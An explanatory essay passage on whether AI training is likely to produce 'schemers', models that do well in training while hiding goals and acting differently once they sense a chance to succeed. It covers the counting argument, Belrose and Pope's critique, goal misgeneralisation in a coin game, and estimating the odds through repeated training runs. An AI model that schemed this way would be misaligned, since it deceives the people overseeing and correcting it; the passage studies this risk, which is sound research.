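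None of these experiments involved goals. The networks classified images, predicted text or computed simple functions, and had no strategic reason to behave well. A poisoned network, like a schemer, does well on training data and badly elsewhere, but it was made by rewarding bad behaviour on other examples. We don't know whether a schemer would have a small region, as a poisoned network does, or a large one because many different goals would lead to scheming. Scherlis and Belrose hope that their method might eventually help to detect scheming.

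### From a count to a probability

Let N be the number of schemers that do well in training divided by the number of other models that do. Let s be the average chance that training produces a particular schemer, divided by the average chance for a particular model of another kind. The odds that training produces a schemer are then

N × s.

The strict counting argument estimates N and assumes that s is 1. Carlsmith shows how weak this assumption can be with an example in which there are 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal, and each step of training can rule out half of the remaining goals. A hundred steps would then overcome the difference, and he understands that a large training run may have more than a million steps.

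But a step can rule out schemers only if something distinguishes them from other models. New examples can distinguish models that have made ordinary mistakes about a goal. A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent in a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Putting the coin in random places in about 2% of the training episodes fixed the problem, although countless strange goals would have fitted those episodes too.

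A capable schemer would collect the coin wherever it was. If schemers and saints would do equally well on each new example, even a million examples don't change the odds between them. Training can then favour one over the other only through differences other than reward, such as the length of their code, the volume of their parameter settings, the computation they need, or the order in which a model learns things. Belrose and Pope believe that these differences count against schemers. They say, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. They put the probability that scheming emerges on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less. But they only sketch this evidence, and rejecting the counting argument doesn't by itself justify such a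 low number, because if we have no idea what s is, a small probability needs an argument as much as a large one does.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest a more relevant measurement, the share of initial parameters from which training leads to a given final behaviour. That share is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour, so it includes both N and s. We could estimate it by training the same system many times from different starting points. If none of 100 runs produced a schemer, we could say with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs with no schemers. We would also need a way to recognise a schemer other than by its behaviour in training, which is as good as a saint's.
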